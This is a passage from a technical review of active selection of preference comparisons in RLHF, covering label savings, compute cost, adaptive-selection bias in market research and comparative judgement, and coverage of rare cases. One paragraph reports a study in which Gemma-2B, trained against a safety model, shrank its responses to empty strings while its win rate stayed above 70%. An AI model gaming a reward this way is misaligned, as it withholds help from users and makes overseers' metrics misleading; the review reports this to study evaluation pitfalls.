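In the second row, accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Those figures are consistent with one of the three runs losing about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. Oh and colleagues call such drops capability collapse. Letting the learner choose the comparisons prevented it on this task for Gemma-2B, the most fragile of their models, and they suggest that the main use of this approach may be to make training steadier.

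That protection was unreliable. Average losses exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. In the last row of the table, only active selection led to a large loss.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had likewise found that selecting by ensemble disagreement sometimes hurt performance.

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the knowledge language models already have from pretraining. If a model needs only a small adjustment in style, a varied random sample of its own responses may be enough to teach it. This explanation is a hypothesis, and they tested only one selection rule. They also leave open whether the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

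### Results from other selection rules

When Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to train a language model, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by their two large-gap rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full unselected dataset. Qwen 3, a model with 235 billion parameters, supplied all the labels.

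Two other teams measured quality at a fixed number of labels and gave no figure for the labels saved. Lin and colleagues had reward models, trained on human choices, label the selected pairs and score the trained language models' answers to 100 prompts. Their gradient-based rule generally led to higher scores than random selection across three language models and two datasets, although in one case the scores had converged by the last round.

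Shen and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of a human rater. They trained a new reward model on the selected comparisons, then measured how closely its ranking of 500 responses to each test prompt matched the existing model's ranking, and how good a response it picked from the 500. D-optimal selection generally did better than random selection on both measures and varied less between runs. It improved further when they selected smaller batches, down to 125 comparisons, and retrained the reward model more often.

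| Study | Source of the labels | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Offline training | More than 10 times fewer labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Three reward models and three GPT-5 versions | Random pairs, online | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen 3 | Random pairs | At least 6 times fewer labels for DPO |
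| Lin and colleagues | Reward models trained on human choices | Random pairs, online | Generally higher scores with the same number of labels |
| Shen and colleagues | Existing reward models | Random pairs | Generally better rankings with the same number of labels |

In all five studies, a model judged the comparisons during the experiment. Human choices entered only through the data that some of these models had learned from.

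### What the selection costs to compute

A rule that saves labels may need more computation. Oh and colleagues found that a cycle of selecting and training took 8.95 seconds with random pairs and 180.93 seconds with their selection rule, or 20.2 times as long. The rule has to generate extra responses and calculate the language model's probabilities for them.

If a graphics processor costs $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds per cycle cost about 14 cents. That is little compared with paying people to label a batch of comparisons, provided the rule reduces the number they have to label. The extra time is harder to justify if a cheap model supplies the labels, or if paid raters have to wait for the next batch.

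Other rules add much less computation. The ensemble of Asghari and colleagues increases the number of parameters by less than 5%, and their version that picks pairs at random also generates sixteen responses per prompt. Shen and colleagues can retrain their small reward network on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, and describe their rule as fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits. Lin and colleagues need gradients for 3,000 responses to choose 50 pairs, but they argue that human labels usually cost far more than computing these gradients.

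Melikidze and colleagues spent roughly 600 hours of processor time generating thirty responses to each of about 61,000 prompts, and only 32 hours running the selection loop. They spent another 600 hours having the judge score every response so that they could test many rules on the same data. In ordinary use, the judge would score only the selected pairs, but the system would still generate thirty responses for every two it used.

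A smaller pool of models could keep much of the benefit. DRTS improved the average score on four benchmarks by 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest models, compared with 0.112 with all thirty.

### Why the results differ

Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against a fixed dataset, while Oh and colleagues compared their rule with random pairs from a continually updated model. A developer who already collects comparisons the second way would save less than tenfold. But this difference in baselines doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Asghari and colleagues also found that selection improved on random pairs from an updated model.

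A selection rule can help only if some pairs in the candidate pool are much more useful than others. If each of ten candidate pairs would provide 0.2 bits of information, any choice is equally good. If one pair would provide 0.2 bits and the other nine 0.01 bits each, a random choice would provide 0.029 bits on average, and a perfect rule would provide about seven times as much.

This may explain why researchers can cite a rich pool of responses as a reason both for and against selection. Oh and colleagues think that random pairs do well because most of the model's own responses are already useful for training. Melikidze and colleagues made the differences between pairs much larger by combining responses from strong and weak models. When they restricted the pool to the fifteen largest models, the improvement with DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the fifteen smallest, it was 0.073, so variety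 in quality mattered more than having the best responses.

The size of the pool also matters. Shen and colleagues usually compared responses to the same prompt, but in one experiment they allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This generally made all the methods more efficient, and the rule that picks the comparisons with the most even predictions improved the most.

A selection rule that does well in one set of experiments can do worse than random selection in another. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling was the best rule they tested. But when Melikidze and colleagues tested it, it improved the language model by only 0.023, compared with 0.046 for random selection, and it also did worse than random for the reward model. It tended to pick two very good responses. On the judge's five-point scale, the preferred responses averaged 4.86 and the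 rejected ones 4.58, which left little difference for the language model to learn from. For DRTS, the averages were 4.75 and 1.97.

Oh and colleagues may also have tested a weak rule, since the method it came from had already ended up worse than random selection in one of Lin and colleagues' tests. The negative result is therefore good evidence against that kind of rule but weaker evidence against selection in general.

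Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show mathematically how a learner can keep choosing unhelpful comparisons. In a simple version of their example, one possible response is worth 1 point and the other two are worth 0. The learner favours responses that might be much better than a fixed reference response, which in this case is the best one. Until it has compared the other two with the reference, it still counts both as possibly much better, so it writes those two almost exclusively. Comparing them with each other doesn't show how either compares with the reference.

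The first comparison leaves out the best response with probability 4/9. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the learner then remains well short of the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the highest possible score to the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. At a ratio of 10, this is about 11,000 rounds. Drawing uniformly from the three possible pairs would include the best response two-thirds of the time. Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a response from the latest version of the language model with one from the previous version.

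Asghari and colleagues request one comparison for every prompt and choose only which responses to compare. Oh and colleagues also choose the prompts, so they can leave some out. A language model's probabilities may be spread out because it hasn't learned the answer, or because the prompt has many good answers, as a request for a poem does. Selecting prompts like the poem request could use up labels without teaching the model much. Oh and colleagues did not test prompt selection and pair selection separately, so it isn't clear which one limited their rule's performance.

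A reward model can use what it learns from one label to score many other responses, whereas DPO trains only on the labelled pairs. When Asghari and colleagues updated their language model without a reward model, it performed somewhat better than with offline training but much worse than with their online method. The reward model could be one reason selection helped their system more than it helped the DPO models of Oh and colleagues.

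In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS beat random selection by 0.081 with DPO but by 0.015 with SimPO, another way to train directly on comparisons. The smaller lead about equals the standard deviation between training runs. DRTS still needed far fewer comparisons to get close to its best result.

A ratio of labels can make a small improvement look large. Suppose random selection reaches a win rate of 70% after 20,000 labels and 71% after 200,000. A rule that reaches 71% after 20,000 labels saves 90% of the labels, but a developer who can collect only 20,000 gains just one percentage point. The result also depends on how many labels an experiment uses before it stops. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports significant gains from adaptive selection when human feedback is scarce, because random sampling then often wastes labels on redundant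 comparisons.

The win rate can also be misleading. Oh and colleagues describe how Gemma-2B learned from the safety model's judgements to write shorter and shorter responses. Their average length fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps, and by step 500 all sixteen sampled responses were empty. The win rate was still above 70%, presumably because an empty response contains nothing harmful. A selection rule that reached this win rate with half the labels would not have saved any useful human work.

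### Simulated and live raters

Simulated raters let researchers repeat an experiment many times, but they may favour methods that would work less well with people. The rater in the DeepMind experiment chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the learner assumes the same model. The rater also has a single, stable set of preferences. Asghari and colleagues built it on a much larger model than the one in training, so that its choices would be too complex for the learner to imitate easily. They expect this to make the results more likely to carry over to people, but have not tested it.

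Melikidze and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators and found that the two agreed 62.7% of the time on one benchmark. A saving measured with this judge could therefore be larger or smaller with human annotators.

It is hard to find a trial from 2025 or 2026 in which live raters answered both selected and random comparisons for a language model. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related study in which ten people with experience of reinforcement learning judged the behaviour of simulated robots, using both an ordinary pairwise interface and a new one that let them explore groups of behaviours. In the new interface, they followed an algorithm's suggestions about two-thirds of the time and otherwise found their own comparisons. Their error rate was 10.8% with the new interface and 12.8% with the old one, but with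 so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Because the whole interface changed, it is unclear from the study how much the algorithm's suggestions contributed.

Live trials would also need to measure time, because the experiments with simulated raters count labels, and people may need longer for some comparisons than for others. If the comparisons the learner chose took 50% longer to answer, a reduction from 60,000 labels to 40,000 would save no working time. A tenfold reduction would still save 85% of it.

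## Does choosing questions from earlier answers distort the results?

Using fewer labels is only useful if the estimates remain accurate. Every set of answers contains some chance errors, such as when a rater misreads a response, clicks on the wrong one or makes a choice they wouldn't repeat the next day. If the comparisons are random, such an error doesn't affect which comparison comes next, and errors in other answers tend to offset it. When the learner chooses comparisons based on earlier answers, the error also influences the next comparison, which may not be one that could expose it.

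Market researchers and exam specialists have studied this problem longer than AI developers have, so most of the evidence comes from product surveys and essay marking. Not all of it applies to reward models.

### How one error can affect the next question

Hauser and Toubia studied a widely used form of adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) that pairs products with nearly equal estimated values. Respondents indicate on a numerical scale how strongly they prefer one product to the other, whereas RLHF raters usually just choose one.

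Their simplest model has a product with two features. Suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth 30 points to a respondent and a logo is worth 20. In ACA, the respondent first compares a bag that has only the handle with a bag that has only the logo. The correct answer is 10 points in favour of the handle, but suppose the respondent's answer is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, so it is either 30 or −10.

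ACA then asks about whichever feature now looks less valuable, by comparing a bag that has it with a bag that has neither. This is the most balanced question left. Suppose the respondent answers it correctly. The value of the other feature follows from the two answers:

| Error in first answer | First answer | Second question and answer | Estimate for handle | Estimate for logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
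| +20 | 30 | Logo: 20 | 50 | 20 |
| −20 | −10 | Handle: 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 10 | | 40 | 30 |

The errors average zero, but both estimates are 10 points too high on average. If ACA always asked about the handle second, the estimates for the logo would be 0 and 40, which average to the correct value of 20.

Hauser and Toubia prove that this two-feature model gives an upward bias whenever the errors average zero and are sometimes large enough to reverse the apparent order of the features. The bias is the same number of points for both features, so it is proportionally larger for the less valuable one. In the example, it is 50% for the logo and 33% for the handle.

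### The winner's curse

Economists call the underlying problem the winner's curse. In an auction for something worth the same to every bidder, the winner probably overestimated its value. Similarly, a rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap tends to pick one whose estimate is too low. Suppose ten pairs all have a true gap of 10, and the current estimate of each gap is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The rule will almost certainly pick a pair with an estimate of 5. The respondent's answer will average 10, which is higher than ACA's estimate, so the update will tend to raise the estimated values of the features.

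Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 respondents who each answered twenty questions about ten features. The true values of the features ran from 10 to 100. The estimates averaged 11.8 for the least valuable feature (18% too high) and 111.6 for the most valuable (about 12% too high).

These errors don't cancel when a company converts the estimates into money. The conversion divides each feature's value by the value of a price cut. The price cut was one of the less valuable features, so its estimate was among the most exaggerated, and a feature worth $150 to respondents appeared to be worth $142. A company that could add the feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

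Further simulations support the winner's curse as the explanation. When Hauser and Toubia dropped the search for balance and picked at random from ACA's other acceptable questions, the overall bias fell from 4.2 points to 0.1. In a more telling test, they kept the questions that ACA had chosen but drew new errors for the answers, and the bias was no longer significant. The bias therefore arose because the choice of questions depended on the same errors that went into the estimates, not because of the questions themselves.

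The bias grew over roughly the first twenty questions and then levelled off. Hauser and Toubia expect that it would disappear if a respondent answered all 1,470 possible questions, but then there would be no reason to use an adaptive method.

They also reanalysed a field experiment on laptop bags, in which 80 people answered questions chosen by ACA and 88 answered a fixed set. The estimates from ACA were 42% larger on average. People would pay about $28 for a handle according to the ACA estimates and about $16 according to the fixed-set estimates, so a company considering a $20 handle would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which it used.

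The winner's curse probably doesn't account for the whole difference. It produced a bias of only 12–18% in the simulations, and the two groups in the field experiment contained different people. Respondents may also exaggerate small preferences to use the whole answer scale. Hauser and Toubia conclude that the bias is real but usually modest, about the size of ordinary response errors.

### Differences between people

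A separate distortion can arise even if nobody makes an error. Suppose respondents' values for the handle and the logo each vary evenly between 20 and 80. After the opening question, ACA asks about the handle only if the respondent values it less than the logo. These respondents value the handle at 40 on average, compared with 50 for all respondents.

When Hauser and Toubia simulated a varied population and pooled everyone's answers, the estimates were 41% too low. Pulling noisy individual estimates towards the population average, a common statistical correction, doesn't work well here because the estimated average is itself wrong. A learner could have the same problem if it tailored comparisons to each rater and then treated all the answers as coming from one person.

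### Graded answers and simple choices

These results concern graded answers, and Hauser and Toubia recommend simple choices as one remedy because the two kinds of answer differ in how informative they are. The typical error in a graded answer is about the same size whatever the gap between the two options, so a balanced pair is no more informative than an unbalanced one. Too much balance makes the estimates worse. If every pair were perfectly balanced, every correct answer would be zero, and it would be impossible to work out how valuable the features were overall. In one set of simulations, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set.

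With simple choices, balance does increase the information, as the formula p(1 − p) shows. Hauser and Toubia also tested an adaptive method for choices, the polyhedral method, on 200 simulated respondents. Its errors did not differ significantly from those of a fixed set of questions. They recommend that researchers who want to keep graded answers use a version of this method that asks about the most uncertain combination of features, without seeking balance.

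This is encouraging for RLHF, where raters usually make simple choices. But the result comes from one method tested on simulated people, and simple choices can also distort estimates, as happened in the essay marking described below.

### The argument for ignoring how the questions were chosen

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) replied to Hauser and Toubia in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*. They argue that once the data are in, an analyst who uses the full likelihood can ignore the way in which the questions were chosen. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded data, treated as a function of the unknown scores. For a series of comparisons, it is the product, over all of them, of

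P(question | earlier answers) × P(answer | question, scores).

The selection rule determines the first factor using only the earlier answers, which the analyst already has. This factor doesn't depend on the unknown scores, so it multiplies the likelihood by a constant and doesn't change which scores fit best. It also doesn't affect a Bayesian analysis, which combines the likelihood with a prior describing which scores were plausible beforehand. The same answers to the same questions therefore lead to the same estimates, whether a selection rule or a random draw chose the questions.

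This and the simulations can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain that adaptive selection changes which datasets are likely to occur, but not the estimate from a given dataset.

They compare this to a familiar example from statistics, which a coin can illustrate. If someone gets a tail and then a head, the best-fitting estimate of the probability of heads is one half, whether they planned to toss the coin twice or to stop at the first head. But if many people toss a fair coin, their estimates average 0.5 when they all toss twice and about 0.69 when they all stop at the first head.

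Hauser and Toubia ask how a method performs over many repetitions with the same true values. Liu, Otter and Allenby ask what to conclude from the one dataset an analyst has. A good prior helps connect these questions. If the prior matches the population the true values come from, Bayesian estimates are correct on average across that population under any selection rule that meets the conditions below, though they can still be too high or too low for particular true values.

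### What this argument requires

The analyst has to include everything that influenced the selection of questions. *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the selection can be ignored if all the data go into the estimation and the starting point doesn't depend on the person's own unrecorded preferences. In the paper's simulations, when the starting point did depend on those preferences, the bias shrank as each person made more choices.

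Hauser and Toubia's main simulation did not meet the condition that the analysis use all the data. ACA chose the questions using respondents' initial ratings of each feature, but Hauser and Toubia left those ratings out when they estimated the values. Including them might have reduced the bias but wouldn't necessarily have removed it, since the estimates in the two-feature example use every answer and are still too high on average.

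An AI developer could easily break this condition too. For example, a reward model trained on last year's comparisons might choose this year's, and the developer might train a new model on this year's alone. The old answers would have influenced which comparisons were chosen without appearing in the new model's training data. The method of Ji and colleagues raises a related problem, because the labels supplied by the model are not new evidence about raters.

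The argument also requires a correct model of how raters choose. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time and click at random the other 10%, but the developer doesn't know this. When two responses' true scores differ by 3, raters following the model would prefer the better one 95% of the time. The random clicks reduce this to 91%, so a developer using the Bradley–Terry model would infer a difference of only 2.3.

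Suppose the selection rule never compares these two responses directly, but connects them through a chain of six near-ties, each with a true difference of 0.5. Random clicks have less effect on near-ties, so the model infers a difference of 0.45 for each, or 2.7 in total. The estimated difference between the same two responses is therefore 2.3 or 2.7, depending on which questions were asked. Collecting more answers or including all the data won't remove this discrepancy, because the error is in the model of the rater.

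Experiments can miss this problem if the simulated rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as in the DeepMind study. Real raters may depart from the model, and they may also answer balanced questions differently from easy ones. The likelihood would have to account for that difference.

### Averages that are too low

A simple average is more vulnerable to this distortion than a full likelihood analysis with a good prior. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove that when an experimenter measures several options and returns more often to those that have done well so far, the average result for each option tends to be too low.

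Suppose two options each succeed half the time. The experimenter tries each once, then makes a third attempt with whichever did better, choosing the first option if they tie. Each option's expected observed success rate is 0.4375, although its true rate is 0.5.

This happens because the experimenter may abandon an option that starts badly by chance, so its low average is never corrected. If an option starts well by chance, the experimenter tries it again, and further results bring its average back down. The bias is largest when the results so far strongly influence whether the experimenter tries the option again.

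This is compatible with the more familiar finding that the apparent winner of a contest is usually overrated. In any one experiment, the leading option has probably been lucky. But a different option may lead in each experiment, and any given option's average over all the experiments is still too low.

The proof has two conditions. A better record must never make the experimenter less likely to choose an option, and the results of an option that isn't chosen must not affect the choice among the others. Rules that favor near-ties don't meet the first condition, because a good result can widen the gap between a response and its closest rival, making a comparison between them less likely. The theorem also concerns plain averages, so it doesn't apply directly to scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry model.

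It is more relevant to a developer who uses raw win rates. Double Thompson sampling, for example, keeps returning to responses with high estimated scores. A kind of response that loses its first few comparisons by bad luck may get few further chances, which would leave its win rate too low.

Nie and colleagues tested two ways to remove the bias. One is to take two measurements each time, using the first to decide what to measure next and the second only for the final estimate. This works for any selection rule, but it leaves half the data out of the estimate. In a test with two options and sixteen measurements, the squared error was 7% higher than with the biased averages.

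Their other method calculates how likely the rule was to make the choices it made, and corrects for this. In the same test, it removed about 92% of the bias and reduced the squared error by more than half. However, the analyst has to know the exact rule, and the experimenter has to add some random noise to the choices while collecting the data, so a developer can't apply the method to comparisons already collected without noise.

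### High reliability from random answers

Selection can also make estimates look more certain than they are. The best evidence comes from adaptive comparative judgement, which schools use to rank students' work. As in RLHF, judges choose between items, and analysts usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to their choices.

The reliabilities reported in early trials were high. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 raters assessed about 350 design portfolios. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

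The statistic behind these figures is called scale separation reliability:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error of the scores) / (variance of the estimated scores).

In the portfolio trial, the standard deviation of the scores was about 4.45 times their typical standard error, which gives 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95. As Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma explain in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, this statistic estimates the squared correlation between the estimated scores and the true ones. The true scores are unknown in practice, so the statistic is calculated entirely from the estimates.

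Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that choosing comparisons adaptively can produce reliability values above 0.8 even when the judgments are random. The correct value would be zero, because random judgments contain no information about quality.

For example, raters might judge 100 essays by tossing a coin. If the first four rounds pair essays that have the same number of wins, as they did in the portfolio trial, about six essays will win every comparison and about six will lose every one. Later rounds mostly pair the apparent leaders with one another. Each leader wins about half of these comparisons, as the model predicts for essays of similar quality. Only comparisons between the leaders and the other essays could show that all the essays are equally good, and the algorithm makes few of those.

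Luck in the early rounds therefore spreads the scores out, which increases the variance in the formula. The standard errors stay small because, under the model, comparisons between similar essays carry nearly the maximum information. Both effects increase the reported reliability.

Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, point out that adaptive exams avoid this problem because their questions are already calibrated, so a candidate's lucky guess can't change a question's estimated difficulty. In comparative judgement, the scores of both essays are provisional. Verhavert and colleagues therefore compared new essays only with reference essays whose scores were already fixed. This method needed fewer comparisons than near-random selection and didn't inflate the spread of the scores.

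An inflated reliability statistic can also lead organisers to stop too early. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) notes that they often end the comparisons once the statistic reaches a target. In Bramley's simulations, a reported value of 0.95 could correspond to a true reliability of 0.70.

### The test with real essays

Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the adaptive method, objected that these simulations did not represent real assessments. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) responded with an experiment on English essays.

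According to Hamilton and Tawn, eighteen examiners compared 150 essays from the GCSE, an exam for 16-year-olds, in pairs chosen adaptively, with about 14 comparisons per essay. Another sixteen compared the same essays in random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. Examiners from the adaptive group also compared nearly every possible pair in a subset of twenty essays, which allowed researchers to measure how far adaptive selection had stretched the scale.

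The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive selection, compared with 0.82 for the full set of comparisons and 0.70 for the random pairs. Adaptive selection may therefore have improved reliability, but by much less than the reported figure suggests. Even that improvement is uncertain, because the scores from the random pairs agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks for these and other essays.

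Adaptive selection severely stretched the scores. Hamilton and Tawn report that the scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairs, 1.77 with random pairs and 1.52 with all the data combined. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an essay one standard deviation better than another would win 99% of the time on the adaptive scale but only 82% on the combined scale.

Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive system, found a similar problem in its own test. Two groups of raters separately ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, and each ranking had a reported reliability of about 0.95. If that figure had been right, the two rankings should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at 0.64. The problem didn't appear in two studies of mathematics work that used the same algorithm, where the reported reliability was about 0.9 and the rankings correlated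 at 0.86 and 0.87.

### How the developers responded

Kimbell, who had worked on the original project, describes the dispute. Digital Assess investigated and changed the algorithm. Its researchers simulated 100 pieces of work over 40 rounds of comparisons, varying how closely the algorithm matched each pair and how well raters could distinguish quality. Reliability was always inflated in roughly the first ten rounds. After that, close matching worked well with expert raters but still exaggerated reliability when raters were inconsistent.

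The original algorithm aimed for a score difference of 0.67 between the two pieces of work. The researchers recommended a minimum of 1.5 to 2.5, and advised users not to trust the reliability figure until at least 15 rounds with a difference of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a difference of 2.5. The Bradley–Terry formula shows what the wider gaps cost:

| Score difference | Chance that the better work wins | Fisher information |
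|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 66% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.07 |

Kimbell discussed the changes with Bramley in 2020. Bramley considered a gap of 1.5 sensible and agreed that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. But he asked whether adaptive selection was worthwhile, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more comparisons. Kimbell answers that adaptive selection is a matter of degree, and that a good algorithm can use some of it while controlling the bias.

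The answer depends largely on how much the work varies in quality. Bramley thought a standard deviation of 1.9 was realistic. If scores are normally distributed with that spread, random pairs carry about 0.12 units of information on average, so pairs with a gap of 1.5 are only about 20% more informative. With a standard deviation of 6.6, which the company's researchers associated with expert raters, random pairs carry about 0.04 units, and pairs with a gap of 1.5 are more than three times as informative. This calculation ignores errors in the estimated scores, but it suggests that cautious adaptive selection saves little unless quality varies widely.

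The two main providers responded differently. RM acquired the algorithm and adopted the recommended changes. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* accepts that the concerns about inflation were real. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive method, according to Hamilton and Tawn.

Researchers still use scale separation reliability. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analysed 101 datasets and concluded that this statistic is a reasonable indicator of agreement between raters if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. The higher threshold wouldn't exclude every inflated value, since Bramley and Wheadon obtained values above 0.8 from random data.

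### Correcting the scores

Hamilton and Tawn looked for a way to keep adaptive selection and correct the scores afterwards. Analysts already adjust scores in comparative judgement, because an essay that has won all its comparisons would otherwise have an infinite score. A common method pulls each score towards the average by an amount that depends on the share of comparisons the essay has won.

The method works well with random pairs, where a strong essay wins most of its comparisons. With adaptive pairs, a strong essay faces strong opponents and wins closer to half, so the adjustment to its score is much smaller. When Hamilton and Tawn applied it to the adaptive data from the GCSE experiment, the standard deviation fell only from 4.60 to 3.76.

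Another method bases the adjustment on the essay's predicted chance of beating each of the other essays, including those it was never compared with. This is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that makes extreme win probabilities unlikely. It reduced the standard deviation to 1.91, compared with 1.34 from the same method on all the data combined. The result is consistent with the argument of Liu, Otter and Allenby, but it also shows how much their approach can depend on the prior when there are few comparisons per item.

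Hamilton and Tawn's preferred correction uses simulation. They estimate the scores, treat these estimates as true, and simulate the whole adaptive assessment 40 times with the same selection rule. They then calculate the average difference between the simulated scores and the original estimates, and subtract it from the original estimates. If an essay has an estimated score of 3 and its simulated scores average 3.8, its corrected score is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

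In tests with 100 simulated essays and 20 comparisons per essay, the method reduced the bias almost to zero for three different distributions of quality. The tests assumed that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. The method also requires knowing the exact selection rule, and Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the GCSE data because the details of the algorithm weren't available.

A developer could use the same method for a reward model with a fixed candidate pool, although each simulation would involve retraining the reward model. If the language model were also learning and writing new responses, each simulation would have to repeat that process too, which would take much more computation.

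### What could carry over to reward models

The distortion should be smaller for a reward model than for a list of essay scores. A reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so training must fit a lucky win for one response together with thousands of other judgments. An essay's score may rest on fewer than twenty comparisons, and the features of other essays don't help correct it. The reward model has less protection for unusual kinds of response that appear in only a few comparisons.

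The label-saving experiments described earlier tested the trained models on separate prompts, so they would probably have revealed any severe distortion. However, they mostly measured win rates and how well the models ranked responses. Doubling every score difference leaves the ranking unchanged, so these tests could miss a stretched scale like the one in the GCSE experiment.

A stretched scale would still matter in any system that uses the size of a score difference. Ji and colleagues, for example, let the model label a pair itself when the difference exceeds 1.5. If the estimated differences were twice their true size, the model would also label pairs with a true difference of just over 0.75, where raters would choose the lower-scored response about a third of the time.

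## Do the chosen comparisons represent the cases and people that matter?

Accurate scores for the compared responses don't show how well the reward model works on everything else. A developer wants the system to work for its target distribution, the mix of cases and people involved when it is used. Random draws from a pool with that mix will reproduce it on average, but a rule that picks uncertain comparisons generally won't.

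D-optimal design takes no account of how often people write each kind of prompt. Suppose 99% of prompts are in standard English and 1% are in a rare dialect. The reward model scores the two kinds using separate features, and every answer gives the same amount of information about its own kind. The determinant that the design maximizes is then proportional to the number of standard comparisons times the number of dialect comparisons. With 100 labels, a split that matches real use gives 99 × 1 = 99, while an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the design assigns half the labels to the dialect. Ensembles can have a similar effect, since models fitted to the same answers tend to disagree most where they have few answers.

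The opposite failure is harder to notice. If the learner is confident but wrong about some kind of prompt, the rule won't prioritize comparisons on prompts of that kind.

### Confident and wrong

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give a simple example of this failure. A learner has to label points on a line as minus or plus using a single threshold, with everything to the left minus and everything to the right plus. The points form four groups:

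| Group, from the left | Share of the data | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Minus |
| 2 | 5% | Plus |
| 3 | 5% | Minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Plus |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It gets only the left half of group 3 wrong, an error of 2.5%.

The learner starts with a few random labels, fits a threshold, and then repeatedly requests a label for the point closest to it. Ten random labels would miss group 2 about 60% of the time. If they do, the threshold starts near the middle of the line, in group 3, and every later label comes from that group. The threshold settles in the middle of group 3, which puts all of group 2 on the wrong side, an error of 5%. Collecting more labels only locates the wrong threshold more precisely. Unlike the errors that carry over from one question to the next, this one can occur even when every answer is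 correct.

The mistaken assumption is that some threshold can classify all the data correctly. If one could, a single minus in group 3 would prove that everything to its left was minus too, including group 2. The same kind of inference makes active learning so efficient in the best cases. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta calculates that when a perfect threshold exists, a learner can find it by repeatedly halving the range, using about 20 labels where random selection might need a million.

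The equivalent assumption in RLHF is that some setting of the reward model would reproduce raters' choices on every prompt. Suppose raters prefer longer answers to most questions but shorter ones to questions about emergencies. If the early comparisons include no emergencies, every model in an ensemble may learn that longer is better and confidently apply this to emergencies. A large network could learn the exception, but only from comparisons about emergencies, which the selection rule would have no basis for selecting when the models already agree.

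One remedy is a better measure of confidence. Dasgupta describes an algorithm that keeps every threshold consistent with the evidence, instead of only the best one. After it receives labels from the two outer groups, it keeps all the thresholds between them. Some put group 2 on the plus side and others on the minus side, so the algorithm requests labels from that group.

Dasgupta and Hsu's method sorts the unlabelled points into clusters and samples at random within each one, taking fewer samples from a cluster once nearly all its labels agree. But it can waste labels on noise. If one cluster is evenly split between labels and can't be divided any further, the method keeps sampling from it, even though another cluster with 5% of its labels in the minority might split into two parts with one label each.

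### Importance weights

When a rule has over-sampled some cases, the developer can count them less. The importance weight of a case is

weight = share in the target distribution / share among the labels.

Suppose rare prompts make up 1% of use but 40% of the labels, and the reward model agrees with raters on 90% of ordinary comparisons and 60% of rare ones.

| | Share of use | Share of labels | Weight | Agreement |
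|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 90% |
| Rare prompts | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 60% |

The model agrees with 540 of the 600 ordinary labels and 240 of the 400 rare ones, so raw agreement is 78%. With the weights, the 540 count as 891 and the 240 as 6, so weighted agreement is 897 out of 1,000, or 89.7%. The raw figure makes the model look much worse than users would find it. If the rule had over-sampled easy cases, the raw figure would have been too high.

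The same weights can be used in training, by multiplying the push from each answer by its weight.

### Selection probabilities must be known and above zero

In this example, the developer knows how common each kind of prompt is, but usually there are too many kinds to list. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) avoids this problem by making selection partly random. Its algorithm considers candidates one at a time, gives each a probability p of being labelled based on the answers so far, and then makes a random draw. If it requests the label, it gives the answer a weight of 1/p. A candidate with a 20% chance therefore counts five times when selected and zero times otherwise, so it counts once on average.

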